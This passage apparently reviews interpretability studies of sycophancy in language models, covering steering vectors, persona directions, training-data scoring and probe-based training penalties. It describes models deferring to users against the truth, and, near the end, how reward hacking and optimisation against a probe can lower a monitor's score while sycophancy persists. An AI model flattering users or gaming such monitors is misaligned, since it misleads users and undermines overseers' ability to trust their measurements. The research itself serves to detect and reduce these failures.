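Buchan concludes that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently, so a shared representation would not explain the vector's lack of specificity. He applied PCA separately to 149 activations from sycophantic agreement and 54 from factual agreement, then compared the subspaces formed by the leading components. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the similarity of the ten-component subspaces was 0.153, compared with an average of 0.317 for random divisions of the same activations.

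He then measured how much of the steering vector lies in each subspace. With ten components, the sycophantic subspace contained 31.4% of the vector's squared length and the factual one 33.4%, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio was 0.90 with five components and 0.97 with twenty. The vector therefore overlaps about equally with both subspaces, so this measure doesn't explain why steering changes sycophantic agreement so much more.

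For a detector, the vector's construction matters more than this ratio. The better a threshold separates agreement from disagreement, the more correct agreement it will flag along with sycophantic agreement. Activations from before the answer predicted agreement on held-out topics with an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 8, but that figure measures how well they detect agreement, not sycophancy.

The two kinds of agreement could get quite different scores despite the ratio of 0.94, because PCA subtracts each group's average and a detector would use the difference between those averages. For example, sycophantic agreement could average a score of 3 and factual agreement a score of 1 while both subspaces contained a third of the vector. The direct test is to project both groups onto the vector and calculate the AUROC between them, which Buchan doesn't report.

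The subspace result also needs checking. Buchan describes the activations as coming from the last token before the reply, with random sampling as the only source of variation. But that activation depends only on the prompt, so it should be the same for every sample from one prompt. Seven sycophantic topics and six facts give at most 20 different prompts. Twenty points can span at most 19 dimensions, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 19-dimensional space would have an average similarity of about 0.53. Random divisions of the same points should score even higher. The reported similarity is only 0.317, which suggests that activations differed between samples of the same prompt and is hard to reconcile with the description. Even if the subspaces are distinct, the difference could reflect subject matter, since one group of prompts is mostly about preferences and the other mostly about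 science and history.

Buchan suggests that the distinction between deference and agreement might be clearer in individual attention heads than in the residual stream, but he did not run the dual-stance test on heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona steering damaged coherence more when applied to the residual stream than when applied to selected heads.

### The same vector under three prompts

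Buchan also changed the prompt. In a neutral version, he asked only whether the model agreed with the statement, and in an expert version, he told it to give an honest assessment as an expert. He tested three matters of taste and three facts, using the vector from the casual prompt at half its earlier strength. The table gives agreement in percent.

| Prompt | Taste, unsteered | Taste, steered | Correct facts, unsteered | Correct facts, steered |
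|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Neutral | 5.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Expert | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

Without the friendly framing, the model endorsed almost nobody's taste. The sycophancy in this study therefore depends on a prompt that encourages the model to act like an agreeable friend, and it may have little in common with abandoning a correct answer when a user objects.

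The vector reduced factual agreement most under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. All three facts are affirmative statements (the Earth is round, humans cause climate change, the moon landing was real), so the ambiguity of "no" can't explain the drop. The fall from 30 to 21 is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 30 answers per condition.

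Buchan proposes that the casual setting both elicits sycophancy and reduces the vector's effect on factual agreement. He also suggests that the vector may overlap with a direction for refusing requests. Alternatively, a vector derived from one prompt may have different effects under another, as Tan and colleagues found for many behaviours. None of these explanations has been tested directly yet.

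Switching from the casual prompt to the neutral one would also make a detector that only recognises agreement much less precise. If it flagged every "yes" in the unsteered answers, 65% of the answers it flagged under the casual prompt would be sycophantic (about 56 sycophantic agreements and 30 correct ones). Under the neutral prompt, only 9% would be sycophantic (3 sycophantic agreements and the same 30 correct ones).

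These results come from one main model with its weights compressed to 4-bit precision, which may alter the geometry of its activations. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B-Instruct, which agreed with both sides on mostly the same topics as the main model. But steering lowered its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

### Separate directions for true and false claims

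Vennemeyer and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They report separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Steering along one direction changes the corresponding behaviour and largely leaves the other two unchanged. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B and repeated the steering in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiments used arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual claims. In each example, a user makes a claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5 or that it is 6, and the response either repeats or contradicts it. Repeating a true claim counts as genuine agreement, and repeating a false one counts as sycophantic agreement. The researchers kept a question only if, under a neutral prompt, the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and the correct answer's log-probability exceeded the next-best answer's by at least 1. Without steering,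 the model almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic responses used to compute the direction.

Each direction is a mean difference between one behaviour and all the other responses, taken at the end of the response. The negatives for sycophantic agreement therefore include genuine agreement, unlike the negatives used for CAA and Buchan's vector.

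In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier based on these directions separated agreement from disagreement but distinguished the two kinds of agreement with only 53% accuracy. In the late layers, that accuracy was 93%. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 at layer 25, then partly converged again.

Steering also appeared to be selective. Averaged over Qwen3-30B's layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. The genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points and the others by at most 0.4.

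These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a single direction for saying yes could have passed both tests. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall. The researchers added the first vector and subtracted the second. Adding a plain "yes" vector would have raised only sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it would have lowered mainly genuine agreement.

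They also tested the method on TruthfulQA questions without the knowledge filter, where neither rate was at its limit.

| Vector and coefficient | Sycophantic agreement (%) | Genuine agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | 49.6 | 5.3 |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | 50.7 | 9.1 |

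One vector mostly raises agreement with false claims, while the other mostly raises agreement with true ones. A single "yes" direction can't easily explain this difference. It is the study's best evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be controlled separately, although the effects are small. Subtracting the sycophantic vector removed only about 9% of the sycophantic answers. It also removed about 3% of the genuine ones, but there were so few of these that 3% is only around five answers out of 2,451.

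In another test, users pressed a false presupposition over several turns. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors' effects on how often the model reversed itself were closer, at 0.14 and 0.10.

### Agreement plus falsehood

The two agreement directions may be separate without either of them representing deference. Describe each response by two numbers, 1 or −1 for whether it agrees with the user, and 1 or −1 for whether it is false or true. The four kinds of response are then

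sycophantic agreement (1, 1), genuine agreement (1, −1), correct disagreement (−1, −1) and incorrect disagreement (−1, 1).

If all four types of response are equally common, as the published counts suggest, subtracting the average of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives (4/3, 4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, −4/3). These directions are perpendicular, even though the example has only two features, agreement and falsehood.

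The example also reproduces the change between layers. If the falsehood feature has strength t relative to agreement, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

(1 − t²) / (1 + t²).

It is 0.99 when t is 0.07 and 0.07 when t is 0.93. The directions would separate this way if the model detected agreement in its early layers and later computed whether the statement was true.

Selective steering also follows. Adding (1, 1) pushes the model both to agree and to say something false. These pushes favour the same answer when the user is wrong, so sycophantic agreement rises, but they oppose each other and roughly cancel when the user is right. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector adds (−1, 1), which makes the model contradict users who are right and has little net effect when the user is wrong.

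The comparison of token positions by Vennemeyer and colleagues fits this account. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions from the last token and the one before it separated the behaviours almost perfectly. Two tokens before the last, the AUROC was 0.68 for arithmetic and 0.56 for factual claims. A model can classify a statement as true or false only when the statement is nearly complete. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a supplied response might never put the model in a state of deference that earlier tokens could reveal. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

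A direction that combines agreement and falsehood could still be a good detector of factual sycophancy. If a model agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 while representing that claim as false, its behavior is very nearly what the detector should find. A model that lacks the correct answer should score lower when it agrees, because it doesn't represent the claim as false. But the direction would fail to detect a model that agrees with both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, since neither claim is false. That would fit the poor transfer from facts to opinions that Baez and colleagues found in Llama.

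The praise direction avoids this problem because the researchers varied praise independently of whether the claim was true. It had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions. But their data contain no deserved praise, because the user is always introduced as a Caltech professor asking a simple sum. The direction may well respond to sincere compliments too.

### Why the two studies disagree

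The studies give different answers largely because they put correct agreement in different places.

| | Buchan | Vennemeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sycophantic answer | Agrees with either side of a matter of taste | Repeats a false claim that the model can correct |
| Place of correct agreement in the contrast | Same class as sycophantic agreement | Opposite class |
| Activation | Described as the last token before the reply | End of the reply |
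| Layers | 8, after trying 8, 16 and 24 | Every layer, with the clearest separation in the middle or later |
| Main steering test | Reduces agreement | Raises sycophantic agreement or reduces genuine agreement |

Buchan's vector therefore retains what sycophantic and correct agreement have in common. He also steers at a quarter of the model's depth, where Vennemeyer and colleagues would expect mostly a general agreement signal. Steering that early doesn't fully explain his result, since correct agreement also fell when he steered at layer 16.

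Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why a mixed vector still reduces sycophancy. They cite Nora Belrose's proof that a mean difference overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of the labelled concept, even when the labels mix different things. Such a vector can therefore change several behaviours at once, including sycophancy.

A fair comparison would run the dual-stance test on a vector whose negatives include correct agreement. For opinions, the positives could be cases where the model agrees with both sides of a topic, and the negatives could be cases where its agreement reflects a stable preference, as with books and movies. This would keep plain falsehoods out of the data, but the model would need enough stable preferences on topics similar to those where it defers.

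### Steering toward a doubting role

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tests whether reducing sycophancy requires a sycophancy vector. The researchers took existing role vectors from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps the characters a model can adopt, such as an editor or a jester. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, and compared the results with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 questions on politics and language research.

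The test used 300 multiple-choice questions on philosophical views, each presented with the options in both orders. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the user's option, followed in parentheses by the percentage-point change in how often the model chose it.

| Vector | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Sceptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
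| Devil's advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.25 (−2.1) | −1.06 (−10.3) |

On average, the three doubting roles changed log-odds 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. They changed 103% as many answers as CAA in Gemma, but only 62% as many in Qwen. In Qwen, random vectors also produced more than half of CAA's change in log-odds and changed more answers than the judge did. The Gemma result is therefore more convincing, even though its log-odds percentage is lower.

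The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17 in Gemma and 0.11 in Qwen. In Gemma, the sceptic vector pointed slightly toward sycophancy, with a cosine of 0.06. In Qwen, its cosine was −0.10, so about a tenth of its length lay along the anti-sycophancy direction. Since both vectors had the same coefficient, that component should account for only about −0.2 of the sceptic vector's −1.82 effect, if effects add linearly.

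Most of the role vectors' effect evidently doesn't come from the CAA direction, but the researchers acknowledge that the vectors may still act on the same later computation as CAA. They propose steering with only the part of a role vector that is perpendicular to CAA. This would show how much effect that part has by itself, but not whether it acts through a different computation.

They also claim that the doubting roles, unlike CAA, preserve accuracy when the user is right. The evidence is 16 clearly true or false claims put to Qwen. The unsteered model handled 12 correctly, the judge 14, the sceptic 13, the devil's advocate 12 and CAA 9. A difference of three answers out of 16 could easily be chance, and the totals combine true claims with false ones, so they don't show how often each model agreed with a user who was right. Random vectors scored 0 because the model hedged, which suggests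 that the scores also depend on how directly it answers. The philosophy questions can't test the claim either, since they have no agreed correct answers.

### Whether sycophancy belongs to the persona

*Playing Devil's Advocate* concludes in its abstract that sycophancy is better understood as "a persona-level property" than as one steerable direction. The role vectors support the claim that there is more than one direction, since several quite different ones reduced sycophancy. But if the persona determined how sycophantic the model is, agreeable roles should increase sycophancy just as doubting roles reduce it. In Gemma, the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator roles changed the log-odds by only −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05, even though Gemma had room to become more sycophantic, siding with the user 59% of the time without steering. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because it started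 at 84%.

Two roles left out of the main results, the scientist and the contrarian, are even harder to reconcile with a persona explanation of sycophancy. The researchers used a tuning set to choose whether to steer toward or away from each role. In Gemma, steering toward both roles reduced sycophancy, but in Qwen the chosen settings steered away from both. A persona theory should at least predict that making a model less contrarian won't make it disagree more. Random vectors also had a large effect in Qwen, so part of the apparent effect of a role there may be a general response to perturbation.

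Directions that aren't personas can also change sycophancy. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, used vectors derived from short stories written to evoke particular emotions. Adding the average of the happy, loving and proud vectors made both models more likely to endorse delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. A "compliance" vector, averaged from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, had the same effect and raised sycophancy in Qwen from about 20% to about 80%.

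In Qwen, the compliance vector had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the positive emotion vector. Without the part they shared, the compliance vector no longer raised sycophancy, but the positive emotion vector still raised it with compliance removed. The post concludes that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy. It also says that what remained of the compliance vector lowered sycophancy, but in Qwen the rate fell only to about 18%, or two fewer answers in 100.

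This experiment is a rare attempt to test approval-seeking separately from warmth. However, a direction derived from stories about people who want approval may not be the one a model uses when it defers to a user. Removing everything these stories share with happiness could also remove part of what approval-seeking means, since people who seek approval usually hope to enjoy it. Because every test prompt contained a false or doubtful claim, the experiment can't show whether the positive-emotion vector increases deference or simply makes the model say yes more often.

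## Projection during and after training

The detection tests so far used models with fixed weights. Developers could also use the projection during training to notice that a model is becoming more sycophantic, find the data responsible, or penalise sycophancy. This is harder because training changes what the model writes and may also change how its activations represent sycophancy.

### Tracking a model through fine-tuning

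*Persona Vectors* tested the first two of these uses with directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination. One test compared the projection at the last token of the prompt with how strongly the response showed the trait, as rated by an LLM judge. Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the two correlated at 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the trait. The correlation was weaker among responses to the same kind of prompt.

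Projections can correlate strongly with sycophancy ratings across system prompts even if they don't predict the ratings of responses under the same prompt. Suppose three responses under a discouraging prompt have projections of 1, 2 and 3 and sycophancy ratings of 10, 20 and 10, while three under an encouraging prompt have projections of 9, 10 and 11 and ratings of 80, 90 and 80. The correlation over all six is 0.97, but within each prompt it is 0. The projection then only shows which system prompt was used, and the developer can usually read that directly.

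To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher can compare the average activation before training, h̄₀, with the average afterwards, h̄₁:

shift = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) · v̂.

*Persona Vectors* found that fine-tuning on data that made a model more sycophantic also raised its projection onto the sycophancy vector. The correlation between this shift and the strength of the trait after fine-tuning was 0.76 to 0.97. The researchers had built many of the datasets to produce bad behaviour, so the result is less informative about the smaller changes that ordinary training might cause.

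*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) proposes taking projection readings at every checkpoint for seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and helpfulness. It extracts the directions once, from the model before fine-tuning, and reuses them for each checkpoint. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but only as long as the model keeps representing sycophancy in the same way.

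Activations can move along a trait direction even when the training text shows no sign of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model with a trait-inducing system prompt generated the training data for a student model. Over 1,000 training steps, the change in the student's activations became steadily more aligned with the teacher's trait vector. When the teacher had a neutral prompt and wrote plain number sequences, the alignment stayed at about 0.1. If sycophancy can also spread this way, reading the training data would not be enough to find its source.

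### Scoring the training data

*Persona Vectors* also screens data before anyone trains on it. It scores a dataset by how far its responses lie along the vector compared with the model's own responses to the same prompts:

ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v̂,

where x is a prompt, y is the dataset's response, y₀ is the model's own response, and a is the average activation over a response. If the dataset's responses average 5 and the model's own average 6, training on the data should lower the projection, even if most other datasets score below 5.

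Yang and colleagues scored the training data of three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, to find out whether sycophancy comes mainly from preference training or from earlier stages. They subtracted a single overall average, so their scores rank the datasets but don't show whether each would make the model more or less sycophantic.

The first check was whether the directions affect behaviour. On 20 open-ended prompts, steering upward by three standard deviations raised a judge's sycophancy rating (0 to 100) from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. Steering downward lowered the rating by 5 to 11 points in all three models. In a separate comparison at layer 15, random directions of the same size had much smaller effects in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3.

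Each of these prompts ends by asking for agreement with something doubtful, such as a plan to propose marriage during a friend's wedding vows, so a direction that only made the model say yes would also pass the check. The multiple-choice results suggest that the direction partly does this. In SmolLM3, steering downward lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.83 to 0.57, but steering upward also lowered it, to 0.65. Yang and colleagues found that strong upward steering pushed the model toward the answer "Agree", even on the 100 of 300 questions where the sycophantic answer was "Disagree".

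They then projected samples of each stage's data onto the direction from the finished model. The table shows these scores and the percentage-point change in opinion sycophancy during the same stage. SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The last stage of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The developers released prompts for this stage but no responses to score.

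| Model | Stage | Average projection of the data | Change in opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Mid-training | +0.020 | +24.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | SFT | +0.025 | −4.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Preference training | +0.025 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | SFT | +0.052 | +8.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Preference training | +0.066 | +2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning | None | +11.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | +0.014 | +12.7 |
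| Tülu 3 8B | Preference training | +0.001 | +7.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Reinforcement learning | None | +1.5 |

Pre-training text scored lowest in all three families, between −0.077 and −0.034. SFT and preference data scored the same in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. Training also used 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to sycophantic data is probably greatest during SFT. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from SFT.

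The ranking of datasets is weaker evidence than it appears, because there were many more SFT datasets than preference datasets. If each family's datasets were ranked at random, SFT datasets would take all four top places 69% of the time in SmolLM3, 49% in OLMo 3 and 26% in Tülu 3.

### What a high score shows about cause

Yang and colleagues say that their scores are not "causally definitive", and the highest-scoring datasets show why. For OLMo 3, the top dataset consists of grade-school maths problems about invented characters. In a typical example, a farmer weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the response calculates the percentage change. Nobody in the exchange has an opinion for the model to defer to. The next two datasets contain Python exercises and more maths. For SmolLM3, the top dataset consists of summaries. A typical example summarises a message from someone who is pleased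 with a colleague's progress, and an accurate summary has to repeat the message's friendliness.

Some of the differences between stages probably come from format and style. Subtracting one average from every score can't remove a constant gap between chat transcripts and web pages, so the chat format may explain part of the distance between pre-training text and later data. Authorship also appears to matter. Yang and colleagues presented human-written Reddit replies as chat, and these scored lower than pre-training text in all three families. The replies differed from the SFT data by at least 0.13, several times the largest gap between SFT and preference data, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to style. Very short answers can also receive extreme scores because each score averages only one or two tokens.

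The scores also depend on which version of the model processes the data. For OLMo 3, dataset rankings from the base and finished models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.66 for SmolLM3 and 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is too low to distinguish from chance. For Tülu 3, whether preference data or SFT data scored higher depended on the checkpoint. With the base model, preference data scored slightly higher, at +0.011 against +0.007.

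Stages with high scores also don't reliably produce large increases in sycophancy. SmolLM3's mid-training and SFT data had almost the same projection, but opinion sycophancy rose by 24.7 points during mid-training and fell by 4.3 during SFT. Tülu 3's preference data scored close to the overall average, and training on it raised opinion sycophancy by 7.2 points. The largest increase in OLMo 3 came from reinforcement learning, which this method can't score.

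Preference training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the difference between their scores may be more relevant than the average score. Chosen responses scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher on average than rejected ones in the three families. If the direction measures sycophancy, preference training rewards sycophancy even where the chosen responses score no higher than SFT data.

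The behavioural results are better evidence about when sycophancy arises. Across three benchmarks and three models, the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained ones. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But these results don't rule out human preferences as a cause, because developers generated much of the SFT data with other models that had already gone through preference training.

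### Sycophancy that filtering doesn't find

A direct way to test whether suspected data causes sycophancy is to remove it, train again and see whether the model becomes less sycophantic. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this for the preference stage of OLMo 3, which uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, had the user reject each answer and tell the model to admit its mistake, and counted how often it changed its answer. By this measure sycophancy rose sharply during DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues found increases of only 2 to 4 points on their benchmarks.

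An LLM judge flagged less than 1% of the preference data as sycophantic, and more of the flagged replies were rejected than chosen. Fel and colleagues then used their own sycophancy vector to choose pairs to discard. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy by a statistically significant but small amount. The tokens that most activated the vector looked much like those that activated random vectors, and they didn't match the passages the judge had flagged. When a language model described those tokens for each layer, it mostly mentioned formatting, boilerplate and the ends of sequences.

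They suggest that the signal is missing because the pairs teach a difference between two models. Most of the chosen replies come from Qwen3-32B and most of the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic on the same kind of test. A student that learns to prefer the larger model's replies may pick up its other habits too, even from pairs in which neither reply defers to anyone. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why scoring examples one at a time was of so little use.

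The result shows that screening by projection has limits, but not that it never works. *Persona Vectors* had more success with datasets that often contained explicit examples of the bad behaviour. A filter is more likely to help when some examples are much worse than the rest than when all of them lean slightly towards the behaviour.

### Penalising a reward model

The idea of using a sycophancy probe to change training is older than most of this work. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put the probe inside an RLHF reward model. If R is the original reward for a response and S is the probe's sycophancy score, the new reward is

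R̂ = R − λS,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 5 and a sycophancy score of 3, and a candid one has a reward of 4.5 and a score of −1. The original reward favours the flattering response. With λ = 0.5, the new rewards are 3.5 and 5, so the candid response wins.

Their first training set contained only opinion questions, in which agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. The probe therefore penalised any agreement, as mean-difference vectors do when built from the same kind of question. To fix this, they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and counted a response as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. Two further sets of open-ended examples brought the total to 398 training and test examples, and the probe reached 94% accuracy at the layer they chose.

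They tested the new reward by best-of-N selection. A language model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the reward model picked the best. They compared the comments selected when the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the comment became more positive when the user stated a liking than when the user stated a dislike.

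With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, selecting from more comments increased this gap under the original reward and reduced it under the penalised one. With the smaller Starling-RM, selecting from more comments reduced the gap even under the original reward, so optimising against a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. The penalty reduced the gap further.

The test resembled the probe's training data, because one of the four training sets consisted of comments on poems that the user liked or disliked. In that set, praise for a liked poem counted as sycophantic and a neutral comment did not. A probe that rewarded neutral comments on every poem, even poems that deserved praise, would also shrink the gap.

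Best-of-N selection is also a mild form of optimisation. It doesn't change the language model, so the penalty only affects which of the model's comments is selected. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to write text it would rarely have produced before, including text that gets a lower score from the probe but is no less sycophantic.

### When a judge and the projection disagree

A small student experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested how reinforcement learning affects the projection. Each prompt contained a science question with two possible answers, and the user said they were pretty sure of the wrong one. The model briefly explained its reasoning and chose an answer. Training used 1,000 of these prompts and a method that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

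In the first condition, the model scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, the experimenter subtracted a penalty of up to 1 for deference, based on GPT-4.1-mini's rating from 0 to 100 of how far the reasoning accepted the user's belief, whether or not the final answer was correct. After training, the experimenter projected the responses to 200 new questions onto a sycophancy persona vector at layer 20. Adding this vector to the activations had raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90 on a separate set of questions, so the vector did affect behaviour.

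The table gives the changes from the original model. A third condition, in the last row, penalised the projection as well.

| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judged deference | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, first run | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, second run | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Correctness, judge and projection penalties | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

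In both runs with the judge penalty, deference fell when measured by the judge but rose when measured by the projection. The increases in projection were statistically significant but very small, at about 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of 2.22 among the original model's responses.

The model's answers suggest that the judge is more reliable here than the projection. The user was always wrong and there were only two options, so each additional correct answer is one fewer endorsement of the user's claim. On 200 questions, the model gave a net 10 more correct answers in the first run and 16 more in the second. These gains are modest, and training on correctness alone produced a gain of 7, but they make it more likely that the projection rose for some reason other than deference.

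The experimenter also asked whether the projection rose because the model wrote different text or because its new weights processed text differently. Let P₀ be the projection as measured with the original model and P₁ the projection as measured with the trained one. If y₀ is the original model's response and y₁ the trained model's, the total change splits into two parts:

P₁(y₁) − P₀(y₀) = [P₀(y₁) − P₀(y₀)] + [P₁(y₁) − P₀(y₁)].

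The change in projection has two parts, one from the text of the responses and one from the model's weights. In the first run with the judge penalty, the text contributed +0.32 and the weights −0.03, so the original model would have shown about the same increase when reading the new responses. The judge and the projection therefore scored the same text differently, and the result is not evidence that training hid sycophancy inside the model while removing it from the responses.

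One plausible reason is that the vector came from a different kind of conversation. It was built using instructions to flatter people, validate their opinions and say what would please them, in reply to open-ended questions about subjects such as diet and social media. The responses here were short explanations answering science questions, and a change in tone or vocabulary could easily move them a tenth of a standard deviation along such a vector. The judge was also an imperfect measure. Its average score fell mainly because moderately deferential responses became non-deferential, while most of the highly deferential ones remained.

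### When the score becomes the target

In the third condition, the reward also included the projection, measured in standard deviations:

reward = correctness − judge rating/100 − (projection − average)/2.22.

Penalising the projection reduced it by 2.76, or about 1.2 standard deviations, which was by far the largest drop in the sycophancy score. Sycophancy itself did not clearly fall. Judged deference dropped by only 1.69 points, which was not statistically significant, and the model gave just one more correct answer than before training.

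The scale of the penalties explains much of this. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as turning a wrong answer into a correct one or reducing the judge's rating from 100 to 0. During training, the experimenter measured the projection with the original model, and on this measure the final responses scored 2.01 lower than before. This drop added about 0.91 to the reward. The fall in judged deference added 0.017 and the additional correct answer 0.005, so about 98% of the improvement came from the projection.

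The remaining 0.75 of the drop came from the trained weights, which made the same text score lower. This part of the drop could not have earned reward directly, because the original model did the scoring during training. It was presumably a side effect of learning to write low-scoring text. A developer who monitored training with the current model would have seen the whole drop of 2.76 and might have taken it for a great success.

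A score can predict sycophancy well in ordinary responses and still fail as a target, because training is free to change whatever else the score responds to. Suppose the score is the sum of deference d and warmth w. In ordinary responses the two tend to rise and fall together, so the score is a fair guide to deference. Now let training reduce the score by a fixed amount in the easiest way. If the difficulty of changing each feature grows with the square of the change, with weights c_d and c_w, the reductions satisfy

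reduction in d / reduction in w = c_w / c_d.

If deference is nine times as hard to change as warmth, 9 points of a 10-point drop in the score come from warmth and only 1 from deference. The trained model would sound much colder and defer almost as often. The same argument applies to an LLM judge, but a judge that responds to more features of a text may leave fewer easy ways to get a good score from it.

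The experiment is too small to show that projection penalties generally fail. It used one model, one task, one layer and one weighting of the penalties, with only one run of the third condition. A weaker projection penalty might have reduced both measures. The descriptions of the vector also conflict, with activations averaged over the response in the main account but taken only from the last token in the appendix.

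Fel and colleagues had much better results with a penalty that doesn't ask the projection to fall. During DPO, the model learns to increase a margin, which measures how strongly it favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Their most successful penalty was the square of

projection × sensitivity of the margin to the projection.

A response can therefore lie far along the sycophancy direction without being penalized, as long as the model's preference for it doesn't depend on that direction. In OLMo 3 7B, the method kept sycophancy close to its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all the capability gains. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than training with a lower learning rate, which lowers capability along with sycophancy. The method also worked in the 13B OLMo 2 and 32B OLMo 3 models.

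Even this penalty made the original direction a slightly worse detector, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931 during training. A new probe trained on the current activations still classified every example correctly, so the information was still there, but the best direction for reading it had changed. In separate experiments on reward hacking, where a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task, Fel and colleagues found that detection worsened much more when training could lower the probe's score by changing the activations. Retraining the probe restored detection there too.

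Training a new probe doesn't always solve the problem. In experiments with image classifiers, a penalised concept sometimes disappeared from the layer and sometimes remained in a form that only a non-linear probe could detect. Retraining the probe also requires new examples labelled without using the old score. A developer who has only the original projection can't tell whether a falling score means that the model has become less sycophantic or that the direction no longer measures sycophancy.
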